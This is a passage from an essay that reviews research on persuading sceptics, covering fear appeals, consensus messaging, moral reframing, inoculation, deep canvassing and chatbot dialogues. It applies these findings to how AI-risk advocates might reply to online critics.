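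Average concern can also rise while a warning backfires with a minority, for example if nine people in ten become slightly more worried and the tenth becomes convinced that the whole subject is a scam. To detect this, researchers would need a large sample, a control group and a separate analysis of people who were sceptical beforehand. They would also need to ask participants afterwards what they think of the speaker, because a warning could raise someone's estimate of the danger but lower their trust in the person who gave it.

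## What does research on science communication say about persuading sceptics?

Giving people facts usually moves their beliefs towards the evidence, even when the facts are unwelcome, but often only a little. Conversations that respond to a person's own reasons with evidence have produced some of the largest changes, while short messages typically shift opinion by a few percentage points. Most of this research is about climate change, health or conspiracy theories, where the researchers had good grounds for thinking they knew the right answer. Nobody has such good grounds on whether AI will cause human extinction, and several of the persuasion methods can also spread false beliefs.

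### Do facts help?

Scientists often assume that members of the public who disagree with them lack information and will change their minds once they have it. Critics call this the deficit model. Dan Kahan found, however, that Americans who knew more science were no more worried about climate change than those who knew less. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of "The 2024 State of the Climate Report"* describes two studies in which scientific information did little to change attitudes to climate change, whatever form it took, though some versions had modest effects among Democrats.

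Facts can fail to persuade sceptics when they have nothing to do with why the sceptics disagree. Another chart of AI progress won't persuade a viewer who thinks AI-risk advocates are paid to frighten people, especially if an advocate made the chart.

For a time, many researchers believed that facts often strengthen the beliefs they contradict. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had existed. This "backfire effect" became famous and suggested that arguing with sceptics could do more harm than good.

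The backfire effect has proved very hard to replicate. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports that Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of the experiment on different issues and found the effect on only one. Further experiments brought the total to 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and the researchers concluded that people generally heed facts.

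Guess and Coppock looked for backfire in three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the information, though only 11 were statistically significant. The minimum wage experiment is the most relevant to YouTube, because its nearly 1,200 participants watched online videos, some of them by the video blogger John Green (Hank Green's brother). Among people who had leaned against a higher minimum wage, those who saw two videos supporting it were afterwards 0.77 points more favourable on a seven-point scale than those who saw one on each side.

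In the death penalty experiment, evidence changed people's beliefs about the facts more than their support for the policy. Participants read two invented research reports on whether executions deter crime. Reading two reports that found a deterrent effect, rather than two that found none, raised belief in deterrence by about one point out of seven among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. It raised support for the death penalty by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. A viewer could likewise accept new evidence that AI is dangerous and barely change their mind about pausing AI development.

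These are averages, so a few people may still have moved the wrong way. But an advocate who stays silent for fear of making sceptics more stubborn is probably worrying about the wrong outcome, because the facts are much more likely to have a small effect or none.

### Fear, and something to do about it

*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains the usual model of how people respond to a frightening message. In this model, people judge how serious the threat is and whether they can do anything about it. If they see a serious threat and an effective response, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If they see a serious threat but no good response, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

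Some people also become hostile towards the person who frightened them. *Appeal to fear in health care* traces this observation to Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who in 1953 listed aggression towards the communicator among the defensive reactions to alarming messages. Someone who calls a presenter brainwashed may be reacting this way, but they could equally have listened calmly and thought the argument was bad. An advocate who assumes that every critic is afraid can use that assumption to ignore criticism.

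Fear persuades people on average. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people, and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they included actions people could take, and showed no sign of backfiring.

Researchers still dispute how useful fear appeals are. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long debate in which opponents argue that fear makes people defensive and works only in rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, which matters more than what people say they will do, and it found that adding fear made no difference to how many people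 got a tetanus vaccination.

Extinction is also a harder case than tetanus, because a frightened patient can remove most of the danger of tetanus with one injection, but nobody can protect themselves from superhuman AI by changing their own habits. Climate change is a closer comparison, since people can reduce either danger only by acting together.

The largest recent comparison of methods, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 expert-submitted ways of getting people to campaign on climate change. The study involved 31,324 Americans, with a control group that received none of the methods. Afterwards, participants could take actions such as sharing a video, signing a petition, writing to their representatives or giving money.

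In the most consistently successful method, researchers told people about campaigns that had worked, said that taking part would make them happier, and asked them to write about their own experience. This increased public campaigning, such as joining a group or attending a march, by ten percentage points, and political action by six. Methods that combined a frightening or angry message with possible solutions worked less well. Follow-up studies suggested that both the evidence of success and the positive emotion contributed to the effect.

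For AI, the equivalent would be telling viewers about the Senate's vote to remove a ban on state AI laws, then about something similar they could help with now. Many videos about extinction offer nothing like this. But Goldwert and colleagues were trying to get people to act, not to change sceptics' beliefs. They also failed to measure lasting effects, because only a quarter of participants answered a second survey two weeks later.

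An earlier international comparison found that the best method depends on the goal. Writing a letter to a child about the future increased support for climate policy the most, while making people feel bad was the most effective way to get them to share information on social media. If the same is true of AI, a creator who judges videos by how widely they spread could end up favouring frightening ones, even if gentler ones would win more support for a policy.

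### Telling people what experts think

Consensus messaging means telling people what share of experts agree on a claim. It works on people who have underestimated that share and who trust experts enough to care. On climate change, it has a large underestimate to correct. At least 97% of the scientific literature supports the claim that humans are changing the climate, but people in Britain put the figure at about 65%.

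Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, showed 10,527 people one of three messages. One said that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, a longer version added that 88% of climate experts call the situation a crisis, and the third was unrelated. The short version raised people's estimates of expert agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but their own belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10. It had no direct effect on support for public action. The longer version was no more effective than the short one.

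People learned the number, but at most about a fifth of the change in their estimates carried over to their own beliefs. Encouragingly for anyone trying to reach sceptics, the message did more to correct the estimates of people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned to the right, because they had started further from the truth.

Another large study, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that messages about the scientific consensus did the most to persuade people that the world has warmed, but raised that belief by only a few percentage points. None of the ten increased donations.

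The obvious objection to using this method for AI is that experts disagree widely about the chance of extinction. An advocate who says "experts agree that AI will kill us" is making a false claim that a sceptic can quickly check.

Accurately reporting that experts are divided can also weaken an advocate's case. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some people read that 97% of climate scientists agree and others read that 63% do. Lower agreement gives people less reason to believe. Something similar may have happened in AI Impacts' poll, where the message about expert opinion did worst.

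Experts agree more on some narrower claims. In a November 2026 survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. A sceptic who thinks that only a fringe group is worried would learn something from that. An honest message would also have to say that the figure is a majority, not a consensus, and that it measures support for a policy.

### Speaking to the audience's values

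Liberals and conservatives tend to argue from their own values, but an argument about harm or fairness may not persuade someone who cares more about loyalty or sanctity. In moral reframing, the speaker keeps the conclusion but gives reasons that fit the audience's values. In 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that describing pollution as a threat to the purity of nature largely removed the difference between liberals' and conservatives' attitudes to the environment.

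Later, larger tests support a weaker version. Goldwert's comparison included a message from Feinberg and Willer about keeping America's natural wonders pure and sacred, which was among the best methods. It increased financial support for climate campaigns by seven percentage points among Republicans, while most of the other methods had little effect on them. A purity message also did well in Voelkel's comparison, according to ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*.

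Voelkel and colleagues found that the messages in their study worked about equally well on both parties. If a message designed for conservatives also persuades liberals, it may work mainly because it is a good message, not because it matches conservative values.

Three further experiments help explain this. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked 3,455 people about their values before giving them a message on climate change. Care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Messages that matched a person's top value helped modestly across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong guess about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

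This is a rare case of real backfire, and a reason to be wary of trying to win over conservatives by talking about God and the family. Unlike a speaker at a conservative conference, a YouTuber doesn't know who is watching. If Reinero and colleagues are right, the safest guess is that most viewers on both sides care about people getting hurt.

Appealing to values the speaker doesn't hold can also look insincere. A secular researcher who suddenly talks about sanctity gives suspicious viewers good reason to think someone has coached him. Advocates can avoid this by having someone who sincerely holds the value give the warning.

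### Warning people in advance

Correcting a false claim after it has spread is difficult. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* notes that fact-checks often miss the people most vulnerable to misinformation, and that a false claim can continue to influence people who have accepted the correction. Inoculation is meant to prepare people before they encounter misinformation, by warning them that somebody may try to manipulate them, showing them a weakened example of the technique, and explaining what is wrong with it.

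Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five 90-second videos, each about one manipulation technique. One covered ad hominem attacks, in which someone attacks a speaker to avoid answering the argument. Compared with people who saw an unrelated video, its viewers were better at spotting such attacks in made-up social media posts (by 0.45 standard deviations) and at judging which posts to trust (by 0.19).

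The researchers then ran two of the other videos, on emotional language and false choices, as YouTube advertisements. About 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some of these viewers saw a headline and were asked which technique it used. Including a comparison group that hadn't seen the videos, 22,632 people answered. Viewers did better than the comparison group, but by slightly less than the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would interest them. If half of people would have answered correctly without a video, the improvement is between four and five percentage points.

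Unlike a quiz, a social media feed doesn't prompt people to look for manipulation. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed the video on emotional language to people scrolling through a simulated feed. In four experiments with 3,832 participants, the video reduced the sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed was invented to test that one technique. The effect disappeared when the researchers used real tweets or added posts that used other techniques.

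Inoculation could still help protect a particular message. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes research in which people saw a message about the scientific consensus on climate change and then a claim that scientists disagree. Inoculation preserved most of the message's effect for members of both parties. An AI-risk video could similarly warn viewers that some people will call its speakers a cult, and explain which parts of that criticism are fair.

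But inoculation against manipulative techniques applies to true claims as well as false ones. Many warnings of extinction use highly emotional language, and a trained viewer could easily see *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a false choice. Such a viewer might reject the warning for its style, whether or not it is correct. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that their manipulative examples were not always false.

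### Long conversations and chatbots

In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published a field experiment on doorstep conversations about transgender people in Miami. Over about ten minutes, canvassers relied less on arguments than on asking voters to recall a time when somebody had judged them for being different, and to consider what that had in common with transgender people's experience. Among 501 voters, those who had these conversations were less prejudiced than those who had talked to a canvasser about recycling, and the difference remained three months later.

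The method, known as deep canvassing, depends on listening. In a later experiment about immigration, Kalla and Broockman found that arguments alone had no effect, but adding a non-judgemental exchange of stories to the same conversation produced a small change that lasted at least four months.

Trained canvassers are expensive and can't talk to millions of viewers. The method may also not work for AI risk. Hearing how a stranger has suffered is a good reason to be less prejudiced against people like them, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine would resist shutdown. The method seems better suited to countering the accusation that advocates are deluded, because a friendly conversation with an advocate could show that they are reasonable.

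Chatbots can hold persuasive conversations much more cheaply than people can. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The main analyses included 2,044 believers, according to figures the researchers corrected in September 2026. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%. The reduction persisted two months later and occurred even among people with deeply held views.

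The size of the effect surprised many people, because conspiracy theorists are thought to be immune to evidence. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a follow-up with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations worked just as well when participants thought they were talking to a human. This suggests that the effect didn't depend on their trusting a machine more than a person.

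Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then removed possible causes one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. The chatbot remained effective when they:

- warned participants that it would try to change their minds;
- presented the conversation as a debate;
- told the chatbot to inform people and not to persuade them;
- roughly halved the length of its answers;
- replaced the whole conversation with one message written for that participant.

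The only change that made it much less effective was telling it to persuade without using facts or arguments. The first experiment was large enough to detect a halving of the effect but could have missed smaller differences, so tone may still matter somewhat.

This looks like the opposite of what Kalla and Broockman found, since arguments had no effect in their conversations but produced nearly all of the effect here. Most of the difference probably comes from the topics. People who believe the moon landing was faked have reasons for believing it, and a well-informed opponent can show that those reasons are wrong. Prejudice against a group may depend less on reasons.

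The results support a limited form of the deficit model. Information can be very persuasive when it answers a person's actual reasons for a belief, whereas general information does little. But few people know enough to answer whatever a stranger brings up. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans could do about as well as the chatbot if they had comparable evidence to hand.

Some beliefs about AI-risk advocates resemble those in these experiments. People who call the warnings a psyop are alleging a secret plot, and their claim can be checked against evidence such as how worried Americans already were before the campaigns began. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test of the same kind of conversation in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, so researchers could also try it soon after a story like Jacob Coxon's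 resignation.

Doubting that AI could cause extinction isn't a conspiracy theory, and there is no settled evidence to refute it. A chatbot could correct mistakes about what AI can do today, but on extinction it could only present arguments that experts dispute. The chatbot would also come from a company with an interest in the answer. Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about their beliefs. When an AI assistant argued for a political view over eight weeks without saying so, users' opinions hardly changed.

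### Do radicals help moderates?

Audiences also judge a movement by its most extreme members. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of radical activists, good or bad, on how people see moderate ones.

Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones in 2022, with 2,772 people who read about animal rights or climate groups. A moderate group gained support when another group in the same movement used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderate group looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory in 2024. After the campaign group Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway, Britons who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of the moderate group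 Friends of the Earth.

That second result is a correlation, and the radicals may still harm the cause as a whole. In 2020 Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that staged them, much as civil disobedience by scientists lowered trust in their field.

Most radicals in the AI-risk movement make a radical demand, a worldwide halt to work on superhuman AI, but they pursue it with books, petitions and peaceful protests. If Simpson's result applies, that demand alone won't make a group that wants safety testing look more moderate. Moderates also benefit from the comparison only if the public can tell the groups apart, and people use "doomer" for everyone from Eliezer Yudkowsky to an academic who favours audits.

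### Informing or persuading?

These methods can work even when the speaker is wrong. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers allowed chatbots to lie and told them to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. The chatbots changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive. People who were talked into a conspiracy theory rated their chatbot as more informative than people who were talked out of one rated theirs.

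More reassuringly, large changes of belief were more common when the chatbot argued against the conspiracy theory, and a later correction could reverse the effect of arguing for it. Instructing a chatbot to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Requiring accuracy therefore does more to favour the truth than relying on audiences to recognise lies.

No such rule applies to fear, moral language and stories. A lobbyist who wants people to ignore the danger can frighten them about China, appeal to patriotism and describe a child whom AI will cure. If both sides use these methods equally well, the better-funded side is likely to win, whether or not AI is dangerous.

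Advocates also have to allow that they may be wrong. People who know the subject well disagree enormously about the risk of extinction, so many of them must be badly mistaken. If advocates give an audience accurate evidence, including the best objections, instead of frightening people into agreement, the audience can notice a mistake and correct it.

Manipulation does not clearly work better than openness. In the 2026 experiments, a chatbot told to inform people did about as well as one told to persuade them, and warning people of its aim did not noticeably reduce its effect. A speaker who hides an aim also risks being found out. This weakens the usual defence of manipulation, which is that worrying about the purity of one's methods seems self-indulgent if AI could kill everyone within a few years.

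Informing people isn't neutral either, since somebody has to choose the facts. The chatbot told to inform people still gave them evidence against their beliefs. A reasonable test is whether the speaker would mind the audience knowing how they chose their evidence and what they left out. A speaker who passes this test could leave the audience less worried about AI, since counterarguments seemed to have that effect in AI Impacts' poll. An advocate committed to informing people has to accept that result if it happens.

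### Replying to "these people are brainwashed"

Suppose somebody writes "these people are brainwashed" under a video about extinction from AI. Each method suggests a different answer.

| Method | A possible reply | Evidence behind the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | "Here are ten charts of how fast AI is improving." | Weak, and the charts don't answer the accusation |
| Fear and action | "This could kill your children. Write to your representative tonight." | Good on average in health, much less certain for collective dangers |
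| Expert opinion | "More than half of AI researchers in a recent survey want to slow or stop the most advanced AI." | Good for correcting what people think experts believe, slight for their own beliefs |
| Shared values | "You don't have to like these people to want companies to stop gambling with other people's lives." | Modest, with some risk if the speaker guesses the values wrongly |
| Inoculation | "Some comments will attack the speakers. Check whether they also answer the argument." (Posted before the comment appears) | Good in quizzes, poor in realistic feeds |
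| Listening | "What gave you that impression? I've believed things because my friends did, too." | Good for reducing prejudice face to face |
| Tailored evidence | "Which people do you mean? Geoffrey Hinton made his career outside this movement. You're right that many of the others know each other and share donors." | Good for conspiracy beliefs, including with a single message |

The comment is about the speakers, so the first two replies don't address it, and the second could confirm the commenter's suspicions. The reply about expert opinion partly answers it by showing that worry extends well beyond one social circle. The reply about values changes the subject to policy. This may be a good choice for winning support for safety rules, since people who distrust each other can still agree on those.

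Tailored evidence has the best support, though nobody appears to have tested it on this accusation or in video comments. The person replying has to find out what the commenter means and know the answer, and the reply includes a concession because part of the criticism is true. Listening helps, since asking "which people do you mean?" is a way to get the information needed to tailor the reply.

A calm, specific reply could help persuade other people who read the exchange, even if it doesn't persuade the commenter. Readers tend to trust factual comments more than personal attacks.
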